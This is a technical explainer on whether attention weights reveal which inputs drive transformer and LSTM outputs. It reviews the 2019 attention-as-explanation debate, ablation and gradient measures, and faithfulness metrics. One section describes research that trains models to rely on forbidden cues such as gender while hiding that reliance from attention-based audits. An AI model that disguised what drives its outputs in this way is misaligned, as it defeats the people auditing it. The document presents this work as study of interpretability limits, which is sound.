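# Attention weights as measures of input influence on transformer outputs

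## What an attention weight is and what influence means

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that rewrite them. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets tokens take in content from one another. For each pair of tokens, it computes an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one token takes from the other. People often want to know which parts of the input a model's output depended on, and attention weights seem to show this. The model computes them anyway, so collecting them takes almost no extra work. Many scoring methods therefore rely on them, but researchers have disputed since 2019 how well the weights measure influence.

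### One attention head

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the form of attention it uses. The basic unit is the attention head. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors for it: a query, a key and a value. The query matters when the token is the reader, the one taking in content. The key and the value matter when it is a source, one that others read from. To decide how much reader i takes from source j, the head multiplies i's query with j's key (a dot product), divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension d, and applies a function called the softmax:

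a(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σₘ exp(s(i,m)), where s(i,j) = q(i)·k(j) / √d

The softmax makes each weight positive and makes the weights of one reader sum to one. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the dimension. The head then adds up the sources' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

o(i) = Σⱼ a(i,j) v(j)

Suppose the third token in a three-token text attends to all three tokens, with scores of 0, 1.95 and 0.69. The exponentials of these scores are about 1, 7 and 2, which sum to 10, so the weights are about 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Each weight is the share of the third token's attention, in one head, that goes to one source token. If the second token's score fell, the other two weights would rise, even though nothing about those tokens had changed. A weight also doesn't reflect the size of the value vector it multiplies, so a weight of 0.7 on a value vector close to zero adds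 almost nothing to the head's output.

### The rest of the layer

The 2017 model runs eight attention heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices, then joins their outputs and multiplies the result by another matrix. Its encoder, the half that reads the input, has six layers, so each pair of tokens has 48 attention weights. Anyone who wants one number per pair has to combine them.

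The residual connection adds the token's previous vector, x, to the attention output. Layer normalisation then rescales the sum to a standard size, giving LayerNorm(x + Attention(x)), though many later models normalise before the heads instead. The attention weights describe only the Attention(x) term, so even when all of a token's attention weight goes to other tokens, the result can still consist mostly of its own previous vector.

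After attention, a small network called the feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. It can strengthen or suppress the information that attention just brought in, and the attention weights don't reflect this change.

Models that generate text also need a causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later tokens. The model sets the scores of those later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights become exactly zero. Models built this way are called decoders, and nearly all of today's chat models are decoders. BERT, the Google model that researchers used in many of the early tests, has no causal mask, so each token can attend to tokens on both sides of it.

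With the mask in place, a two-layer, three-token model might have these weights, with one row per reader and one column per source:

| Reader | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 |

### Why higher weights point to mixtures

In the first layer, a source vector stands for one input token. In the last layer of this small model it no longer does. Token 3 gives a weight of 0.7 to position 2, but the vector at position 2 already took half of its first-layer reading from token 1. Following attention alone, 0.35 of that 0.7 leads back to token 1. (Attention rollout, a method that multiplies the layers' weights together, extends this bookkeeping to a whole model, with an allowance for the residual connection.)

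Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated how much BERT mixes information from different tokens. They computed how strongly a tiny change to each input token would affect each vector inside the model, and expressed the results as shares of the total. In texts that averaged 58 tokens, a token's share of the vector at its own position had a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. An even split over 58 tokens would give each less than 2%, so the vectors still depended disproportionately on the tokens at their own positions. In the last two layers, the original token was the largest single contributor about 70% of the time. A simple linear map could also identify the original token from among those in its sentence for 93% of the last-layer vectors.

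Being able to recover a token from a vector is weak evidence that the token mattered to the output, though. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position in a decoder with smooth components, random starting parameters and ordinary gradient training. Even a comma therefore almost surely changes that vector, but its effect on the output may be negligible.

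In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained copies of several models to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors of a single token. Determiners and punctuation gave the best reconstructions, and nouns gave some of the worst. So a large attention weight on a comma may in effect be a large weight on the clause before it.

### Influence as the effect of a change

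Influence, unlike an attention weight, is the change in the model's output when someone changes the input. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a set of tokens as influential if removing them would substantially affect what the model generates. There are several ways to remove, or ablate, tokens, and they are not equivalent.

Deletion cuts the token from the text, which moves all later tokens up one position and may make the sentence ungrammatical. Replacement puts another token in its place, so the later tokens keep their positions. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) swapped each token for a random one of the same class, such as a letter for a letter, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the end-of-text token as the replacement and measures the change in the score of a fixed, stored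 response. Hiding leaves the token in place but stops other tokens from attending to it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this with an attention mask in every layer and head.

The gradient is the slope of the output f with respect to the input vectors X. It predicts the effect of a small change Δ through the approximation f(X + Δ) ≈ f(X) + ∇f·Δ, but swapping one word for another is rarely a small change. One backward pass through the model computes the gradient for all tokens at once, without ablation.

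These measures disagree even for a simple invented sentiment classifier. It reads "The film was dull and boring" and predicts "negative". It gives each word a strength, adds the strengths, multiplies the sum by 4, and caps the result at 4. "Dull" has strength 1.2 and "boring" 0.5. Possible replacements include "slow" with strength 0.5, "brilliant" with −1, and a supposedly neutral filler token with 0.3. All other words have strength zero. The strengths in the sentence add up to 1.7, which gives 6.8 when multiplied by 4, so the score is capped at 4.

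| Change to one word | Fall in score, "dull" | Fall in score, "boring" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it or hide it | 2 | 0 |
| Replace it with the filler | 0.8 | 0 |
| Replace it with "slow" | 0 | 0 |
| Replace it with "brilliant" | 6 | 3.2 |
| Small change (gradient) | 0 | 0 |

"Boring" has no influence when measured by deletion, but a good deal when measured by replacement with "brilliant". The gradient is zero for both words because a small change to either leaves the score at its cap. Deleting both words lowers the score by 4, twice the sum of the effects of deleting each separately. Deletion and hiding give the same result here only because this classifier ignores word order. They would generally give different results in a transformer.

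Real models have the same problem. Jin and colleagues ranked tokens by influence twice, replacing each token with a different random substitute the second time, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. They also measured influence with gradients instead of replacements. On two of seven test sets, attention rollout then matched or outperformed a method that had beaten it in every replacement test.

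The choice of filler matters too. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares setting a token's vector to zero with inserting a padding token, and finds that the methods rank in the same order either way for Llama and Qwen models. It avoids start and end markers as fillers because these can become attention sinks, which draw a lot of attention while adding little content. *DeltaTrace*, however, uses an end marker. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) concludes that every way of masking has a weakness, since zeros and averages can feed the model signals that were absent from its training.

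One answer is to average over many likely replacements. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) did this for sentiment classifiers. Averaging gave low scores to punctuation and the word "to", which had scored high when their vectors were zeroed. A comparable remedy for gradient methods is to add up the slopes along a path from a blank baseline to the real input. According to *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), the results depend heavily on the baseline and the path, and can still understate influence where the output changes abruptly.

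A claim that a token "influenced" an output is incomplete without a description of how the token was changed. No blank replacement is neutral for every model, so a test that uses only one measures the effect of that replacement along with the effect of the token.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A faithful token score therefore reflects what the output depended on. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlights on content words and would make better decisions, but the highlights would reveal nothing about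 the model's reasoning. They argue that human judgement should therefore play no part in a test of faithfulness.

The point applies to the finding about punctuation above. A zeroed vector may well give a comma a high score in error, but nobody can dismiss a comma in a modern decoder just because it looks uninformative to a human reader. When Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted function words and punctuation from the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell from 43.0% to 35.1%, though some of that fall could come from the broken text itself.

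DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) found that agreement with human judgment and faithfulness to the model can differ widely in *ERASER*, a benchmark of texts in which people had marked the relevant evidence. On reports of medical trials, attention in a small pre-transformer network matched the human markings much better than gradients did (0.506 against 0.016, where 1 is perfect), but removing the tokens that attention ranked highest changed the prediction no more than removing random ones. The network was poor at the task, so this single result is limited evidence. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that evidence marked by people need not do well on tests of faithfulness either.

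Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model will fail on some input. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure that degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open validation problem, in which different proxies rest on different assumptions.

### How to score a score

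The most direct proxy is a rank correlation between the method's ranking of the tokens and their ranking by the effect of ablating each one alone. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a token's two ranks and n is the number of tokens. If a method swaps the top two of four tokens and ranks the others correctly, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Noise in the ablations limits how high a method can score. Based on Jin and colleagues' figures, a method that has a correlation of 0.6 with the effects of a single replacement does about as well as a second replacement would.

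DeYoung and colleagues use two measures that remove tokens in groups. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class on the full input x, and r the tokens a method ranks highest:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A good choice of r has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, *low* sufficiency (some later work flips the sign). In the film classifier example, the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) can turn the score z into a probability, which is 0.982 for a score of 4 and 0.881 for a score of 2. Choosing "dull" then gives a comprehensiveness of 0.982 − 0.881 = 0.101 and a sufficiency of 0, while choosing "boring" gives a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.101. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens so that the result does not depend on one cut-off.

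For generated text, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the top-k drop, which is the fall in the log-probability of the response Y to the input X after ablating the k highest-scoring sources:

top-k drop = log p(Y | X) − log p(Y | X without the top k)

For "dull" alone, this is ln 0.982 − ln 0.881, or about 0.11. A logarithmic scale suits long responses, whose probabilities are always tiny, because a fall from 10% to 1% counts as much as a fall from 100% to 10%.

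The top-k drop checks only the head of the list. The linear datamodeling score checks all of it. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, devised it for a different problem, tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples, where each test means training a model again on a random subset of the data. With tokens, each test costs one run of the model. One ablates many random sets of tokens, predicts each outcome by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain, and takes the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes:

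LDS = ρ(actual probabilities, sums of the remaining tokens' scores)

Keeping both words of the film review, only "dull", only "boring" or neither gives probabilities of 0.982, 0.982, 0.881 and 0.5. Scores of 0.6 for "dull" and 0.3 for "boring" give predictions of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, for an LDS of 0.95. Swapping the two scores lowers the LDS to 0.63. No pair of scores reaches 1, because the measure adds the scores of the words kept, while the cap prevents their effects from adding up. For an LDS of 1, "boring" would need a score of zero when "dull" is present and a positive score when it is absent.

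## The first tests of attention as an explanation

Before the transformer, language researchers added attention to recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. By 2019 many researchers were colouring the words of an input by attention weight and presenting the result as an explanation of the prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) and *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) found that the weights were poor guides to what the networks relied on. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that Jain and Wallace's experiments didn't support such a broad conclusion.

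The dispute mixes up three claims. The first is that an attention explanation is unique, meaning that no very different set of attention weights would have produced the same prediction. The second is that it is plausible, meaning that people find the highlighted words convincing. The third is that attention weights predict the effects of interventions, so that changing or removing a heavily weighted word alters the output more than doing the same to a lightly weighted one. Only the third is about influence, and it can be true when the other two are false. For example, a dozen sets of attention weights might give the same output, while the set the network actually uses still ranks the words correctly by their effect.

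### One attention layer over a recurrent network

Most of the early tests used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text once forwards and once backwards. At each word it produces a vector, the hidden state, which can carry information from anywhere in the text. A single attention layer then assigns one weight α(t) to each hidden state h(t) and adds up the weighted states. For a two-class task, an output layer with parameters θ turns the sum into a probability:

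p = σ(θ · Σₜ α(t) h(t)) = σ(Σₜ α(t) c(t)), where c(t) = θ · h(t)

Here σ is the logistic function, and c(t) is the score the network would give if all the attention went to position t. The prediction therefore depends on a weighted average of the scores c(t). The network is convenient for testing because each text has only one list of weights, with no heads or layers to combine. But the weights apply to the LSTM's hidden states, which already mix information from different words.

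### Comparing weights with gradients and deletions

Jain and Wallace trained such networks on ten datasets, including film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries and questions about short stories. For each test text, they ranked the words by attention weight and compared that ranking with two others. The first ranked words by gradient, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The second ranked them by leave-one-out effect, which is how much the output changed when they deleted only that word.

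They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For the LSTM, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. The average τ between attention and leave-one-out effects ranged from 0.05 to 0.44.

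They also trained a network without the LSTM, in which each word's vector reaches the attention layer without any information from its neighbours. The average τ with gradients then rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. On the IMDb film reviews it was about 0.65, compared with 0.37 for the LSTM. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the LSTM mixing information between words before attention is applied. The weight on the hidden state at "film" may reflect information carried over from "dull", two words earlier, and inspecting the attention layer would not reveal this.

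Jain and Wallace acknowledged that Kendall's τ is a flawed measure here because it counts every pair of words equally, even though most words in a 2,000-word discharge summary don't matter and their ranking is largely noise. They answered that noise should lower every correlation. But gradients agreed with leave-one-out effects better than attention did, by more than 0.2 on average, except on one dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing.

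The argument is weaker for transformers. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared attention with five newer scoring methods on an LSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For DistilBERT, they used attention rollout to get one score per token. The LSTM results were similar to Jain and Wallace's. For IMDb reviews, attention correlated with the other methods at 0.20 to 0.25, while those methods correlated with one another at 0.56 to 0.94. On DistilBERT, attention's correlations with the other methods were similarly low, at 0.13 to 0.25, but the other methods also disagreed with one another. Excluding two pairs of methods that work in mostly the same way, they correlated at only 0.07 to 0.14.

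Low agreement with such methods can't count against attention when the methods agree even less with each other. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using rank correlation between methods as a test. They recommended asking people whether the explanations match their intuition about the task, but that would test plausibility rather than influence. Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out comparison at least partly avoids the objection to rank correlation, because deleting a word and rerunning the network directly measures one kind of influence.

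### Zeroing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith used an easier test. They asked only whether the weights identify the hidden states that matter to the layers after attention, and ignored the computation before it. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the output layer again. Without the rescaling, the summed vector would shrink towards zero in a way that did not occur in training.

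Their networks sorted Yahoo Answers questions by topic and predicted the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews, with five or ten classes per task. Some networks applied attention to all the words of a text, while others built a vector for each sentence and applied the final attention layer to those vectors. Before the attention layer, the networks had a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder that mixes only close neighbours, or no encoder. The two attention designs, three encoder options and four datasets gave 24 networks.

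Removing the highest weight nearly always changed the output distribution more than removing a random one, and the exceptions were mostly near-ties. This supports attention as an explanation, but even when the two weights differed by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero. In the recurrent networks with attention over sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84 to 90% of texts, although most of these texts had only a few sentences. Redundancy probably explains part of this. A question about sport may mention sport in three sentences, any one of which would be enough to classify it, just as "dull" alone was enough for the film classifier in the previous section.

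Serrano and Smith removed attention weights one after another, from the top of a ranking, until the predicted class changed. A ranking that puts the most influential weights first should need few removals. They ranked the weights by size, at random, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by the product of gradient and weight. Ranking by size usually needed fewer removals than random order. But in ten of the 16 networks with an encoder, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by size for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

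A gradient with respect to an attention weight measures how much the hidden state would contribute per unit of attention, which the weight alone does not measure. Ranking items by gradient worked better for identifying the whole set of important items, but ranking by attention was often good enough to identify one of them. In 14 of the 24 networks, removing the single item with the highest attention weight changed more decisions than removing the single item with the highest gradient.

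The encoder affected these results too. In recurrent networks with attention over words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a very large fraction of the weights before the decision changed, even though they had excluded texts whose class never changed. A much smaller fraction was enough with the convolutional encoder, and a still smaller one with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention also generally did as well as gradients or better. Two groups working independently thus found that attention weights predict the effects of interventions fairly well when each vector stands for one word, and much less well when a recurrent network has spread information across the vectors.

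### Different weights, same prediction

The most famous argument in the dispute is about uniqueness, or whether different attention weights could produce nearly the same output. Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and its hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one experiment, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was tiny, even when one word had most of the attention weight. For one negative film review, in which "waste" had a large weight, shuffling changed the predicted probability by a median of 0.006.

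Jain and Wallace also searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. For classification, this meant shifting the output distribution by at most 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap. For a large share of texts, the search found weights close to that maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words can't both be responsible, so a picture that highlights either one is misleading.

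The formula for p shows why such weights are easy to find. Suppose four hidden states have scores c of 4, 2, 2 and 0. Attention weights of 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 give an average of 2, and so a probability of 0.88. Weights of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5 give the same result, as does putting all the attention on the third word. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which leaves an enormous number of ways to reach a given average. If the LSTM has spread the evidence so evenly that every c lies between 1.9 and 2.1, no set of weights can move the probability outside the range 0.87 to 0.89.

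In the four-word case, the network could reach the same answer in other ways, but a particular weight may still matter, because shifting the 0.7 from the second word to the first would raise the average to 3.4. When the evidence is evenly spread, the weights hardly matter to the output. The shuffling experiment is evidence of this second case, so it seems more concerning than the search, which looks for the single worst-case alternative.

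Patients whom the network classified as diabetic were an exception. For them, shuffling the attention weights changed the output considerably, and very different weights that gave the same output were hard to find. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words in the discharge summary determine this classification, so the network has to attend to them. They also conceded that the network's attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the weights their search had found.

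### The reply

That concession is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection. A network computes its attention weights using parameters it learned jointly with all its others. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parameters and chosen new ones separately for each text, so they had not produced an actual model that attends differently but makes the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the requirement that an explanation be unique. Attention, they wrote, offers *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, and the existence of another doesn't make it false. They then ran four tests with LSTMs on the two-class tasks.

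Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test was a baseline that gives every word the same weight. If a network does equally well this way, its learned weights contribute little, and altering them is a poor test of attention on tasks that need it. They compared F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. Uniform weights lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks. Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations on the second, which separates hockey posts from baseball posts. Uniform weights lowered F1 more on the diabetes task, from 0.775 to 0.706. The baseline rules out some of the evidence against attention as an explanation, but it does not show that the weights explain outputs correctly on tasks where they matter.

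Another test measured how much attention weights vary between eight training runs that differ only in their random starting values. The runs produced similar weights on the short film-review sentences of the SST dataset. For patients without diabetes, the weights differed widely from run to run, which makes the divergent weights Jain and Wallace found there less surprising. But this variation also means that attention does not give a unique explanation in these cases, and ordinary retraining shows this without an artificial search for different weights.

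Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained complete adversarial models. Each had to imitate the original model's predictions on all texts while keeping its attention weights as far as possible from the original's:

loss = TVD(p_new, p_old) − λ KL(α_new ‖ α_old)

TVD is the distance between the two predictions, KL measures how far the new weights are from the old ones, and λ sets how much the difference in weights counts. Training did produce models with similar predictions but different weights. On IMDb, one reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, with an F1 of 0.905 against the original's 0.902. On the diabetes task, a model with a divergence of 0.409 matched the original's F1 of 0.775, but one with a divergence of 0.646 scored only 0.690. For most datasets, the trained models had to depart further from the original predictions than Jain and Wallace's separate searches had suggested.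 Even so, the claim of uniqueness fails for trained models too, and Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that their results should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation.

Their last test moved the attention weights into a simpler network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each word without context. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help this network too.

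| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| MLP, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| MLP, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| MLP, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| MLP, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

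The MLP did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, and on three of the four tasks it did much worse with the adversary's weights. So ordinary training puts attention on words that carry information about the label. This is good evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence about influence, because a word can be useful for the task even if the LSTM based a given prediction on something else. The adversary's poor results also don't prove that its weights misdescribe the adversary. That model could have used its LSTM to move information to unusual positions and then attended to exactly those positions, where a network without context would find nothing useful.

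Later papers have relied on the phrase "an explanation" when interpreting attention. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, describes it as a consensus that attention maps give at least an explanation of how a model works, and bases its interpretation on attention rollout. But the argument that an explanation need not be unique only addresses one objection to attention. It doesn't show that the highlighted inputs affect the output. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) also relies on the phrase, but it tests for this effect by removing the sentences with the most attention and checking whether the model's predictions change.

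### Models that hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether someone could train a model to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. They marked a set of words as impermissible and added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention on the impermissible words)

The penalty is zero when the impermissible words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of attention approaches 100%. In each task, these words were known to help. In one, the model had to tell physicians from surgeons in short biographies, and the researchers had skewed the data so that gender was a strong clue. In another, it had to label biographies by gender, using labels that came from the pronouns. In a third, the researchers appended an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to each film review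 and made every word of the original review impermissible.

BERT, the only transformer in these tests, kept almost all its accuracy after it was manipulated to put very little attention on the relevant words. On the pronoun task, attention to pronouns in the head that attended to them most fell from 99.7% to less than 0.001%, while accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.9%. A BERT trained without the pronouns reached 72.8%, so the manipulated model must still have been using them. On the film reviews, attention to the review fell from 96.2% to less than 0.01%, and accuracy from 90.8% to 90.7%. The manipulation worked less well on the LSTM, whose accuracy on the film reviews fell from 76.9% to about 61%.

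Pruthi and colleagues also found how some of the models used the pronouns without this showing in their attention weights. When they set the LSTM's attention to pronouns to zero after training, it still classified more than 99% of biographies correctly, because the recurrent layers had copied the information to neighbouring positions. The same change cut the accuracy of a network with no recurrent layers to about 50%. In that network, the pronouns' vectors had become much longer during training, so even a tiny attention weight let them affect the output.

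This is stronger than the argument from alternative weights, since working models compute these weights. It still shows only what training *can* produce when someone aims for it. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey and Vashisht, 2022) partly fills this gap. It studies tasks in which the right answer depends on one small segment of the input, and finds that training can yield accurate models whose attention fails to identify that segment. An existence proof can't establish how often this happens in practice.

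Pruthi and colleagues also ran a small test of plausibility in the same work. Three graduate students looked at biographies with words highlighted according to the LSTM's attention and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said it had for 66% of predictions when shown ordinary attention and for none when shown the manipulated attention, though the model relied on gender just as before. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, only slightly below the 3.00 they gave the originals. Highlights from an adversary of Wiegreffe and Pinter's type scored 1.00, mostly because they fell on a single uninformative word. An explanation can therefore be plausible but badly wrong, and an auditor who looks only at attention could not tell.

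Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with resolving the dispute by separating plausibility from faithfulness. The distinction clarifies what each side was defending, but leaves open how well attention predicts the effects of interventions in any particular model. A plausible explanation also isn't necessarily useful. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) tested with human participants whether attention-based explanations improved their understanding of a model, and concluded that attention can't serve as an explanation.

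### Why not use a saliency method?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the debate had skipped the obvious question of why researchers should start from attention. Most of the papers were about which input words mattered most to a prediction, mostly for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Researchers had already designed input saliency methods for this purpose. These include multiplying the gradient by the input vector, adding up gradients along a path from a baseline, passing the output score backwards through the layers, and erasing words one at a time.

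Their main argument is that a saliency method generally follows the computation from the word vectors to the output, whereas an attention weight describes only one step in the middle, after the words have mixed and before the remaining layers have acted. They also point out that the earlier tests judged attention by its agreement with gradients, in which case researchers might as well use the gradients. Convenience is also a weak reason to prefer attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

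Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, made the comparison exact for a small transformer-like classifier. It has one layer with several heads, a special token whose query q reads the whole text, and a linear output layer W_ℓ. With a single head, the gradient of the output with respect to the vector of token t is

α(t) W_vᵀ W_ℓᵀ + (α(t)/√d) · W_ℓ(v(t) − Σₛ α(s) v(s)) · W_kᵀ q

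where W_v and W_k are the matrices that produce values and keys, and d is the dimension of the keys. The first term is what happens when the token's content changes while its weight stays put. The second is what happens because the change also alters the weight, and it vanishes when the token's value vector equals the weighted average of all of them. Both terms contain α(t) as a factor, which explains why attention and gradients correlate at all in such a model. But both also contain W_ℓ, the output layer, which attention weights ignore.

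Multiplying the first term by the token's own vector gives α(t) W_ℓ v(t), the token's direct contribution to the output. Suppose one word has an attention weight of 0.7 and a W_ℓ v of 0, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a W_ℓ v of −5. The first contributes 0 and the second −1, yet attention ranks the first far above the second. Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't show that the second word counts against the predicted class. In one sentiment example from Lopardo and colleagues, attention ranked "popular" highest, but none of the gradient and perturbation methods did.

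They derived a similar result for LIME, a method that replaces random sets of words with an "unknown" token and fits a linear model to the outputs. For a long text without repeated words, and again with one head, the score of the word at position t is approximately

(3/2) · W_ℓ(α(t) v(t) − α′(t) v′(t))

where α′ and v′ are the weight and value vector that the unknown token would have in that position. LIME thus compares a word's contribution with that of its replacement, and the score is close to zero when the two happen to match. The choice of replacement matters here for the same reason as in the deletion tests of the previous section.

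Lopardo and colleagues favor saliency methods, but their model has no residual connection or feed-forward block, and they warn that the link between attention and gradients may not hold in deeper models. Bastings and Filippova also admitted that some saliency methods are unreliable and that erasing words gives the model unnatural text. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method defines importance through assumptions, such as which baseline it uses or what counts as a missing feature. The case against raw attention is therefore sound for the developer's question, but it doesn't identify a replacement that one could trust without testing.

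### What carries over to transformers

Jain and Wallace limited their conclusions mainly to recurrent networks, and Serrano and Smith noted that attention with several heads, or in lower layers, might behave differently. The most important limit is the recurrent encoder, which moves information between words without using attention weights, so even a complete record of the weights would miss that movement. In a standard transformer, attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Information from different tokens still mixes in the vectors, as Brunner and colleagues found in BERT, but each transfer has attention weights, so one can at least try to trace it back through the layers.

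Using a transformer's attention weights as an explanation requires deciding how to combine hundreds of heads and how to allow for the residual connection. The LSTM classifiers didn't require these choices because they gave each text one list of weights. A test of a single attention layer therefore can't show whether a method that makes those choices well would succeed. The failure of uniqueness in LSTMs also doesn't automatically extend to transformers, although there is some evidence that it does. Lopardo and colleagues cite work on transformers that learned to recognise correctly nested brackets, in which one layer's attention pattern could be nearly random while accuracy remained high.

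The choice of tasks also limited these early tests. A review can contain redundant clues to its class, and uniform attention often classified reviews nearly as well as learned attention. Translation depends more on attention. When Pruthi and colleagues trained a recurrent English-to-German translator, uniform weights reduced its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 24.4 to 18.5. Yet they could cut the attention on the matching source words from 20.6% to 7.0% and still score 23.7. Serrano and Smith's test is also too coarse for models that generate text, because almost any change might alter the next word. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) also criticises the early focus on classifiers, and tests whether shifting attention inside generative models such as Llama 3.2 changes their behaviour accordingly.

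## Adding value vectors to the weights within one layer

An attention weight determines how much of one token's value vector another token receives. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several scores that account for both the weight and the vector. Each score describes a single layer, so scoring the whole model also requires combining the layers, usually by multiplying their matrices.

### The layer's output as a sum

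A layer multiplies its heads' joined outputs by an output matrix W_O. Cutting W_O into one block per head, multiplying each head's output by its own block and adding up the products gives the same result. Leaving out bias terms, the attention output for reader i is therefore

o(i) = Σₕ Σⱼ aₕ(i,j) ṽₕ(j), where ṽₕ(j) = vₕ(j) W_O,h

Here h runs over the heads and j over the sources. The projected value vector ṽ carries a source's content to the reader. In a layer with 12 heads, a reader with 100 sources receives the sum of 1,200 such vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight.

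An attention weight alone doesn't determine the length or direction of the vector a source adds to the attention output. Suppose a source has a weight of 0.5 in each of two heads, and its projected value vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The weighted vectors cancel, so the source adds nothing even though its average weight is 0.5.

The same problem arises within one head. Suppose a token attends to two sources. The first has a weight of 0.8 and a projected value vector of (−0.1, 0). The second has a weight of 0.2 and a projected value vector of (2, 1). The output is (−0.08, 0) + (0.4, 0.2) = (0.32, 0.2). The first source gets 80% of the attention, but the vector it adds is less than a fifth as long as the second source's and points away from the output.

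### Different weights, same output

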